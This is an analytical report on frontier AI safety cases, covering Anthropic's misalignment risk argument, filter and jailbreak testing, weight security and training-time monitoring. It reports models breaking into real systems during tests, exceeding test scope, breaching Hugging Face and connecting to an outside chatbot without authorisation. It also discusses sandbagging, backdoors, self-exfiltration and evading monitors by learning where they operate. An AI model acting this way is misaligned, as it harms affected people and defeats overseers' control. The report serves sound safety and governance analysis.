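Safety cases for advanced AI usually rely on three kinds of argument, according to Stelling and colleagues: that the model cannot do the dangerous thing (inability), that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could (control), and that the model is unlikely to try (alignment). Inability arguments are the easiest to test, but they stop being valid as models improve, so developers of the most capable models increasingly need the other two.

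Anthropic has publicly developed its own version of this approach. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the company's summer 2025 models as a trial and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model acting on its own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from a newer model, Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models", and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

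### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

The fullest example so far is the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. The chapter concerns the risk that a model could use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research, making a later catastrophe more likely. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one, "Model 2", which Anthropic used only internally.

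Anthropic considered eight routes to harm. A model could quietly put too little effort into safety research, or sabotage it. It could help future misaligned models by planting back doors in code or poisoning their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or distort decisions in major governments.

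*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the chapter, explains that Anthropic separates known misalignment from unknown misalignment. The unknown kind could be pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour nearly everywhere, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular situations. For each type, the risk is roughly the product of three factors, which Anthropic rates in words: how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and how likely the safeguards are to fail.

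Claim 1 supports most of the others. It states that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If that is true, finding no sign of serious misalignment is good evidence that there is none. If it is false, a clean record may only mean that the model hides well. The remaining seven claims are these:

| Claim | Anthropic's grounds | Main doubt |
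|---|---|---|
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed misbehaviour was concerning but not catastrophic; the models seemed to be trying to do well at their tasks, with no sign of covert aims | Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect |
| 3. Unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models with similar training showed none; models that Anthropic deliberately misaligned were not subtle about it; such behaviour would probably have appeared in training; Anthropic stress-tested its alignment assessment | Anthropic became less sure of the second ground after the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
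| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Much the same as for Claim 3; also, the models are not yet able to get every step of a catastrophe right | Tests more easily miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations |
| 5. Safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would probably need several attempts; many would happen where monitors operate; Anthropic would notice at least one and respond | A single attempt may be enough if the harm is irreversible |
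| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Anthropic relies more on Claim 3, that this misalignment is very unlikely to exist | Anthropic is not confident of this claim |
| 7. The eight routes are sufficient | They cover what Anthropic could think of after careful work | Nobody can list the routes that nobody has imagined |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | A capable back door that escapes detection is hard to insert, and few people would have a motive | Motives are hard to judge from outside |

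According to the reader's guide, the grounds for Claims 7 and 8 are unsatisfying, and the experiments with deliberately misaligned models are weak evidence for Claim 3. The second criticism seems right. A model trained to misbehave may do so crudely because the training was crude, and a model that became misaligned by accident could be quite different.

Claim 5 is the closest to a calculation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of a model's harmful attempts happen where monitors operate and that the monitors catch half of those, so each attempt has a 25% chance of detection. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that Anthropic misses all of them is 0.75^10, or about 6%. With only one attempt, it is 75%. The argument therefore works well for slow, repeated sabotage but poorly for a single decisive act. Partly for this reason, Anthropic handles irreversible harm separately,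 and argues that it would probably stop a model that escaped or hid in its systems before serious damage followed. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that had learned where the monitors operate could make all ten somewhere else, which is why Claim 1 matters so much.

#### The verdict and its limits

Anthropic's overall risk rating was "low", up from "very low" in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) linked the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

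The chapter admits four limitations:

- the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes;
- capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow;
- models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks;
- some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

The first and third limitations affect the basis of the argument because both would make reassuring evidence less informative. If models behave well in tests because they recognise that they are being tested, Claims 2, 3 and 4 all become weaker, and more tests of the same kind would not help much.

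The evidence also had a known gap. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had misbehaved in one of its tests. Anthropic published the Risk Report ten days later without having reviewed the transcripts. Its own review followed in October. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. These runs do not show that a catastrophe is near, but they are directly relevant to Claim 2, which Anthropic judged before examining them.

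Another search tested the assumption that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In all four cases, the instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, so the cases reveal little about hidden aims. But one break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, even though the assessment's account of the set-up suggests that the model made no special effort to hide it from Anthropic. The wider search is more reassuring, provided that its first stage, which selected only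 about 2% of the transcripts for closer review, did not discard the important ones.

### The dispute over numbers

Stelling and colleagues want every developer to state its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. All twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on this. The companies' frameworks tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition. A developer that states no tolerance still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily examine it. Stating the tolerance also makes it easier to see when the developer relaxes its standards. Stelling and colleagues also want developers to pair each warning level for a model with a required level of protection, and to use risk modelling to show that each pair keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance.

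Stelling and colleagues drew their criteria partly from aviation, where regulators expect a failure that would destroy a large airliner to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Engineers can defend such a figure because they know how often components fail and have learned from decades of accidents. AI developers have no such record, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that methods for estimating AI risk may still be immature. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies they assessed would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, less than on any other part of the assessment.

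Defenders of written arguments object that numerical estimates for unprecedented events are falsely precise. An estimate of 0.3% a year looks like a measurement, even if it comes from multiplying several people's guesses. Readers forget the guesses behind the result, which makes favourable assumptions easy to hide. Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety buffer for a similar reason.

A written argument can also include information that a single number would leave out. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of these reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed alarming information that it did not have to. A written argument also lets outsiders accept one part and dispute another. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that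 the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

But describing probabilities in words still involves guesswork. If "low" means anything from 1% to 10%, multiplying three low probabilities gives a result between one in a million and one in a thousand. Anthropic multiplies verbal estimates in this way in its argument. Adding low probabilities is just as uncertain. Eight independent routes to harm with a 1% chance each give a total chance of about 8%, which many people would no longer call low. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence in August could still support "very low". Without definitions of "low" and "very low", nobody can tell how much the risk rose between February and August.

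The objection that numerical estimates are falsely precise is much weaker against a range with stated assumptions than against a single figure. Extortion has many past cases, so developers should be able to give ranges for it now. For misalignment, a written argument is still better overall, but developers can measure some of its steps. Anthropic, for example, could estimate what share of its models' activity the monitors cover and how often they catch misbehaviour planted by testers. Even before a developer can measure a risk well, it can state how much of that risk it would tolerate.

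Numerical estimates are also easier to check against outcomes. This matters because the Code requires safety margins to take into account the historical accuracy of similar assessments, and accuracy is hard to judge when an assessment is a word like "low", which almost no outcome would contradict. Developers cannot wait for catastrophes to check their forecasts, but they could forecast things they will learn within months, such as how many serious incidents a wider search of their transcripts will uncover, and publish how close they came.

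## Choosing safeguards and security and testing them

When a developer judges a risk unacceptable, it can make the model harder to misuse and harder to steal. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has separate commitments for safeguards such as filters (Commitment 5) and for security (Commitment 6). Safeguards and security depend on each other. For example, most safeguards run on the developer's own servers, so a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) gets the model without those safeguards.

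### From a threshold to its safeguards

A framework can tie a threshold to a list of controls or to a claim the developer must be able to defend. Anthropic has moved from lists towards claims. Its earlier policies defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required measures. The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and still uses it for models that cross its threshold for known biological or chemical weapons. ASL-3 combines filters, access rules for vetted users, a continuing search for ways past the filters, and stronger security.

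For more capable models, Anthropic found fixed lists too rigid. It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers it must cover. For known weapons, the developer should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the model or steal it. For novel weapons, the argument must also cover well-funded teams. For automated AI research, it must cover teams backed by leading states, as well as malicious employees, including the chief executive.

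These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic commits to less for itself. At the novel-weapons threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. An outsider can check a list of controls more easily than an argument, but a list can become obsolete as soon as someone finds a new attack. Specifying the type of attacker helps with both lists and arguments, since a filter that stops a lone amateur may not stop a well-funded team.

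### What each safeguard leaves open

Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards that are robust enough under attack and suit how the developer releases the model. Developers usually combine several safeguards because each has gaps.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Users may talk the model round; anyone who can retrain it can remove the refusals |
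| Filters | Separate programs, called classifiers, check requests and answers and block dangerous ones | New kinds of attack; traffic that never passes through the filter |
| Access for vetted users | Approved people use the model with fewer restrictions | Poor vetting, stolen accounts and dishonest staff at the customer |
| Staged release | A few users or functions come first, and more follow as evidence builds up | Misuse that appears only at a larger scale |
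| Account enforcement | Investigators look for patterns of misuse and ban those responsible | The model may already have helped; people can return under other names |

Refusal training is weak on its own. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that widely known "universal jailbreaks" could overcome the refusals of most current models without filters. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to ignore its restrictions, and a universal one works on almost any question within a subject.

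Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact. It expects that a novice building a biological weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. It is less confident in its safeguards if one session could supply a usable plan. thezvi considers that plausible because an attacker may be stuck on only a few steps, which a single conversation could resolve.

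A wider filter stops more attacks but also obstructs more legitimate science. Anthropic doubts that blocking every use relevant to novel weapons would justify the harm to beneficial biology. Exempting vetted users from the filters reduces that harm. In February, one large life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. Anthropic also offers an unfiltered service on classified US government networks. Since November 2025, it has granted exemptions to named individuals within large organisations instead of to everyone there. Each exemption gives attackers another account to steal, so Anthropic watches for leaked credentials.

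OpenAI used staged release for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but OpenAI delayed full access for outside software and restricted uses that could allow automation at scale. It limited more sensitive uses to vetted security professionals.

Account enforcement can catch misuse that looks harmless in any single message. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas ranging from fraud to conventional weapons. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned accounts and worked with partners to take down networks that evaded its regional blocks. Investigators often cannot tell users'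 intent from their requests. Anthropic did not accuse the biology researchers involved of intending harm, since such research can also lead to vaccines.

#### After the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights removes most of these protections. The developer cannot filter requests on someone else's computer, ban the user or recall every copy. Refusal training remains in the weights, but anyone who has them can train it away. Removing dangerous material from the training data gives longer-lasting protection, because the model never learns it. Anthropic has removed some of this material, but thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly restore the missing knowledge through further training.

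The Code requires developers to consider attacks that retrain the model, and lists withholding the weights at first as one form of staged release. A developer that plans to publish the weights must argue mainly that the model is safe without filters or monitoring, because the developer cannot add either after release.

F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap. Security is not* ranks 31 models on capability and security. GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, came fourth on capability and 24th on security. Openness does not fully explain such gaps. The open model MiniMax-M3 came ninth on capability and tenth on security, while the closed Grok 4.5 had high capability and weak security. F5 sells security products, so it has an interest in the subject, but its main point is sound. The developer of a closed model can still act after release. When the US Commerce Department intervened three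 days after the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic was able to withdraw the model, which no developer could have done with a model people had already downloaded.

### Evidence that a safeguard works

Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires a developer to test a safeguard more thoroughly, including under attack, the more it relies on that safeguard to call a risk acceptable. The developer must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has bypassed, disabled or subverted it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change, so a good result before launch is not enough if attackers later learn new methods.

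#### Missed and wrongly blocked requests

A filter can miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one. Suppose a model receives a million biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Its filter misses 5% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. It stops 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are dangerous. A stricter setting might reduce the misses to 2% but double the wrongful blocks to 1%. That would stop three more dangerous requests but also block about 5,000 more harmless ones.

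A developer should therefore publish both rates together. Anthropic did this for an early version of its filters in January 2025. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. These rates describe a fixed set of prompts, but a real attacker will change approach after each failure. To learn how a filter performs against such an attacker, developers need people or programs that try to defeat it.

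#### Red-teaming and bug bounties

Developers can test a safeguard through red-teaming, in which chosen testers attack it, or through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find weaknesses. In Anthropic's bug bounty, the company gives approved participants eight dangerous biology questions that its filters should block, and uses an automated check to rate how informative the answers are. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. An average of more than 100 people a month took part between May 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier round on filters that the company had not yet deployed, so it could fix weaknesses before attackers could use them.

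A bounty programme that receives few reports provides only modest evidence of safety. Participants may lack the necessary skill, or may sell a discovery to someone who pays more. Anthropic monitors black markets partly for this reason.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that the company showed testers from the two governments' AI institutes its filters' scores to help them direct their search, an advantage that an ordinary attacker would lack. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's August Risk Report, the UK institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels are. That makes a lack of findings from those channels less reassuring.

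By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak of its ASL-3 filters since their launch. It had earlier predicted that highly effective ones would be public on at most 10–20% of days, which could still give attackers a working method for 36 to 73 days a year. Anthropic also admitted that it had taken longer than it hoped to fix weaknesses that testers reported privately, and finding a weakness doesn't lower the risk until the developer fixes it.

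#### Anthropic's automated red-teaming

In October, Anthropic (2026) announced that its automated red-teaming had outperformed its bug bounties on biological-weapons filters. The comparison used bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September. The automated system and the human participants worked on the same eight questions and the same three generations of filters that Anthropic had deployed. Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission for each of the 24 combinations.

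The system won 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic judged the system's findings more substantial overall, which was the standard it had set for itself. It reached this goal before its deadline of 1 January 2027.

This is good evidence that Anthropic can now search for weaknesses much faster, perhaps before each new filter goes live. It does not show that the filters are strong, because a better attack exposes weaknesses in the filter it defeats. The comparison does not measure how many weaknesses remain or how quickly Anthropic fixes them. An attacker with a capable model might also build a similar system.

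The 24 results are not independent, because the same eight questions recur and successive filters may share weaknesses. All the questions concern biology, so the result may not apply to cyber attacks. The human competitors were bounty participants, not the UK institute's specialists. Anthropic's short announcement omits how the company scored the attempts, how much computing power the system used and whether the system had information that the participants lacked. The company plans to publish a fuller account.

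### Security as a separate duty

Under Commitment 6, a developer must protect a model from theft and unauthorised access until it publishes or securely deletes the weights. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little.

The developer first sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The Code describes such a group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyber attacks but no access to the company. The developer must add any other attackers it expects, given its models' current and future capabilities.

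Appendix 4 lists protections for unreleased weights:

- The developer keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy, and receives an alert if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device.
- It encrypts the weights in storage and transit, and decrypts them only for legitimate use, in memory that does not keep them afterwards.
- It limits which people and programs can reach the weights, requires multi-factor authentication, and checks these permissions at least every six months.
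- It restricts physical access to data centres and inspects them for unauthorised people or devices.
- It limits how fast data can leave the systems that use the weights.

The last measure works because weights are very large files. At one megabyte a second, copying a one-terabyte model takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

Insiders may be managers, researchers, industrial spies or the AI model itself. The Code calls for background checks on staff and training in how to recognise and report threats. It also calls for sandboxes, closed computing environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out. The developer also checks training data for tampering. It must then use red-teaming, integrity tests of staff, a team that responds to alerts and, where appropriate, outside security reviews to confirm that these measures work. The developer may substitute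 other measures that achieve the same objectives.

#### RAND's five levels

The research institute RAND described five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each is defined by the strongest attacker it should stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers who look for easy targets;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. routine operations by the most capable states;
5. the highest-priority operations of those states.

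The outside group in the Code closely matches the attacker at RAND's third level. The Code cites the RAND report as guidance but does not require a particular level.

Few public commitments correspond directly to these levels. Anthropic believes that ASL-3 makes theft difficult for most attackers, excluding sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. It recommends that the industry adopt roughly level 4 for models that cross its thresholds for novel weapons or automated research. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, since revised, recommended level 2 for models that could help with biological weapons and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI describes its security in terms of general standards such as ISO 27001.

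Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders is questionable. When it widened the exclusion in May 2025, Anthropic argued that the danger from known weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. But a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model, a possibility Anthropic judged unlikely in its February report. The Code explicitly counts senior managers and researchers as possible insider threats, so Anthropic needs a broader goal than ASL-3 to meet its European obligations.

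#### Why level 4 became a recommendation

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped some of its promises, including Level 4 security, because less careful rivals might not match them. Level 4 security is now a recommendation to the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger very expensive measures. They think the change weakened future commitments, though it lowered no existing protection. They also note that the old commitments had an escape clause if competitors failed to match them.

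Anthropic's argument about rivals is somewhat persuasive when applied to security. If two companies have equally capable models, a state can steal from the one with weaker defences, so the other's expensive protection achieves little. The argument is much less persuasive when one company is clearly ahead, because its model is then the one worth stealing. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and a model that can automate AI research, but it makes no such promise at its threshold for novel weapons.

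The other obstacle is the effort required. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stressed how much work ASL-3 had taken and considered level 5 impossible at present.

### How protection falls short

Even a strong filter can't block misuse in traffic it doesn't check. The Next Web reports that the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters that lasted until April 2026 affected about 50,000 contractors. A setting intended for internal use switched off the filters and the logging, so no reviewer saw the conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often without checks that would have stopped even a low-skilled attacker.

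Anthropic later had a model scan the contractors' messages. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low", partly because similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

Anthropic had regularly sent identical test prompts through its own service and those of two cloud providers to confirm that the filters blocked the same material. But its February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Bounty participants could not have found the gap either, because they attacked a version of the model with the filters on. A developer needs a complete list of the ways people can reach the model before it tests how strong a filter is.

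A few contractors also exploited a flaw to obtain a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without its blocking filters for biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the route the same day.

Vague descriptions of safeguards make their failures harder for outsiders to anticipate. OpenAI's governance framework describes "layered controls" and tightly managed access, and gives some specifics, such as encryption and approval by several people. In the section on safeguards, OpenAI promises measures suited to each model's capability but does not say which measures apply to which tier. ISO 27001 certification shows that a company manages security systematically, but not that it could withstand ten professionals with €1 million. Developers have good reason to keep technical details from attackers,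 but they can still say which attackers they plan for and report how often tests succeed.

Developers may also finish security improvements too late. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete most of a broad set of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October, it reported a prototype of an isolated research environment, but it had mostly measured how much the environment reduced productivity and had not prioritized matching physical protections. If its models can accelerate research this much by early 2027, a model that requires level 4 security could exist months before Anthropic finishes the improvements, which may still fall short of level 4.

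## Reassessing a model during training, internal use and public use

Safeguards that are strong enough when a model goes on sale may be too weak six months later. Further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer can make the model more capable than it was when tested. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, did better on every measure of an RNA design task when Anthropic gave it more time and reports of earlier attempts.

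An assessment just before release also comes too late for some risks. A model can do damage while it is still in training, and employees work with it before the public does. Some models are never released, such as one in Anthropic's August Risk Report that was only for the company's own use.

### Light tests and full assessments

Measure 1.2 of the Code, in the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, sets out two levels of assessment. At the lower level, the developer runs light tests at trigger points that it has chosen and justified in its framework. It might run them every four weeks, at the end of each stage of training, when employees first get access and when the model first gets a web browser. An automated set of questions that runs overnight can be enough, so developers can check for changes with little effort.

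OpenAI's model Astra went through both levels in the summer of 2026. When early tests in August could not rule out the Critical level for cyber capabilities, OpenAI immediately tightened its controls on the model's development by isolating test environments and restricting access to networks and tools. After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. The tighter controls were therefore already in place during the weeks of further testing, when the model was possibly dangerous.

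The higher level is the full four-step assessment. The developer completes it before release, and again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously weakened its case for accepting the risk. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- a condition that the developer named in advance as one that would defeat its case has come about;
- the model's capabilities, its tendencies or the tools it can reach have changed materially, or will;
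- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new findings cast doubt on the earlier tests, or much better tests now exist.

A developer may have to reassess an unchanged model if a rival's similar model causes an accident or if researchers find a better way to test for the danger.

If the developer changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before the changed version goes on the market. If something else prompts the reassessment, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, a developer must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report, based on a full assessment, at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, or if it will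 release a more capable model within a month.

These deadlines all depend on a release. Before then, the developer can continue developing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but it may have only light tests as evidence. If the model is never released, a full assessment may never be due unless a light test or an incident gives the developer a reason to do one.

### A trigger based on computing power

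An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, dated May 2025, used numerical triggers. Anthropic promised thorough testing whenever a model became "notably more capable" than the last one it had thoroughly tested, meaning either a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements in further training and elicitation. The policy required no further testing below these limits, though a senior officer could order it.

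Suppose that the last thoroughly tested model took 1 × 10^25 operations to train, and that its successor will take 3 × 10^26. If nothing but the number of operations changes, the triggers are:

First trigger: 4 × (1 × 10^25) = 4 × 10^25 operations
Second trigger: 4 × (4 × 10^25) = 1.6 × 10^26 operations

Training would end before reaching the third trigger, at 6.4 × 10^26, so the finished model would have used almost twice as much computing power as the version Anthropic last tested.

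Effective compute also accounts for improvements in algorithms. If each operation now achieved as much as three did before, the model would reach the triggers at about 1.3 × 10^25, 5.3 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^26 operations, so Anthropic would test it three times during the same training run.

Testing also takes time. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month of a trigger. If the run lasts 100 days at a steady pace and continues during the tests, it passes the first trigger on day 13. When the results arrive on day 43, training has used about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, more than three times as many as the tested version had used.

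Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model would probably stay below the dangerous threshold even after ordinary improvements, and to forecast how the model's scores might rise before the next round of tests. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Its broadest reassessments are now Risk Reports, which cover several models at once. It published one in February and another in August. It also reports test results in the system card for each new model.

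A six-month reporting interval is stricter than a fourfold trigger only if effective compute takes more than six months to quadruple. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, more computing power and better algorithms together increase effective compute ninefold. At that rate, it quadruples in about seven and a half months, so the six-month report comes first. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would quadruple in under four months and grow ninefold between reports. A fixed interval therefore becomes less strict as AI research accelerates, which is when developers most need to reassess.

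A compute trigger also has weaknesses. Anthropic described how to measure effective compute as an open research question, and training compute does not capture what a model gains from better prompts or tools. The old policy used both compute and time triggers, which still seems the better design.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Developers often release smaller or cheaper versions of models they have already assessed. Repeating the full assessment for each version would take scarce testers away from models that need them more. The Code therefore reduces a developer's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the reference model must already comply with the Code, and the comparison is based partly on benchmark scores.

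The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. If the model qualifies, the developer does not have to arrange an independent external evaluation or give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update. The developer must justify the comparison in the Model Report, so the AI Office can challenge it.

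Small capability gains between successive models can add up to a large one. Suppose that a fully assessed model solves 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, that each successor solves 2 percentage points more, and that the developer skips the full assessment when the difference is 3 points or less. If the developer compares each model only with the one before, it never does another full assessment, even though the sixth successor solves 52% of the tasks. If it compares each model with the original, the second successor, at 44%, requires a full assessment. A developer should therefore compare each new model with the last one it fully assessed.

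Benchmark scores can also fail to show a change in behaviour. Two models may solve the same share of tasks while one deceives users more often or ignores more restrictions. Comparing models for loss-of-control risk therefore requires testing these tendencies as well as skill.

### Evidence from training and internal use

On 18 November, OpenAI published the controls it applies to its most advanced models before and after release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the stages in detail. To move to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

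| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections | Evidence OpenAI gathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments, without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Alerts from training and tests; how easy the model is to monitor; results of simulated attacks on the isolation |
| Internal deployment | In employees' daily work, with access to the internet, Slack and source code | Alignment, filters and monitoring | Behaviour in real work, especially any attempt to send confidential data outside |
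| External deployment | With the public and other organisations | Alignment, filters and investigations | Results of outside tests; patterns of misuse across accounts |

Isolation is strictest at the research stage because the model has not finished its safety training, and OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Research can also involve larger set-ups than public use, such as OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move. Testing a single agent before release might reveal little about what such a group can do.

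Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get round restrictions. OpenAI also replays records of past coding work to see how the model would have behaved. Employees then use it for real tasks. Before public release, OpenAI reviews the alerts from this internal use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed.

Internal use provides good evidence about a model's tendencies because the tasks are real and give the model few signs that it is being tested. It provides much weaker evidence about misuse because few employees are trying to build weapons or steal from companies.

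#### What OpenAI monitors and what it costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and on its most advanced reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, OpenAI also monitored every other use with tools. By November, it was monitoring everything its most advanced models did in research, and all internal use of models with tools.

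The monitoring starts with small detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

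The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This is a weakness of any rule that requires monitoring only above a certain level of capability. If the developer underestimates a model, it doesn't collect the evidence that would have corrected the estimate. Monitoring all advanced models from the start of training avoids much of this problem.

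It also takes more computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output. The figure varies by type of work and excludes the computing power used to adjust the model during training. This is a substantial expense, but a leading developer could probably afford it.

Monitoring reduces harm only if someone acts on the alerts. On 20 September, OpenAI's system detected within 15 minutes that an agent in training had connected to an outside chatbot without authorisation. A person began to review the alert three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It now has a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, so the slowest step is likely to be deciding to give that order.

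OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. Developers would then make the case for a model's safety during training instead of waiting until launch. OpenAI was still writing the framework for this and described full safety cases as an aspiration.

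#### Anthropic's plan to record critical development work

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a broader goal, called "eyes on everything". By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work. It plans to use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or models. The records should help it detect theft, sabotage and tampering with a model's training.

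Such records also let a developer recheck a model's past activity once it knows what to look for. Anthropic discovered one of the break-ins by its models about seven months after it happened, and only because it had kept the transcripts.

Anthropic has not yet put this goal into practice, and it reserves the right to change its roadmap. Under its earlier plan, it checked a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training for conflicts with its constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and a recent repeat again found nothing. The training data may well be sound, but a check that cannot recognise problems would give the same result. Anthropic could test this by planting known faults in a sample and counting how many the check finds.

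### Monitoring after release

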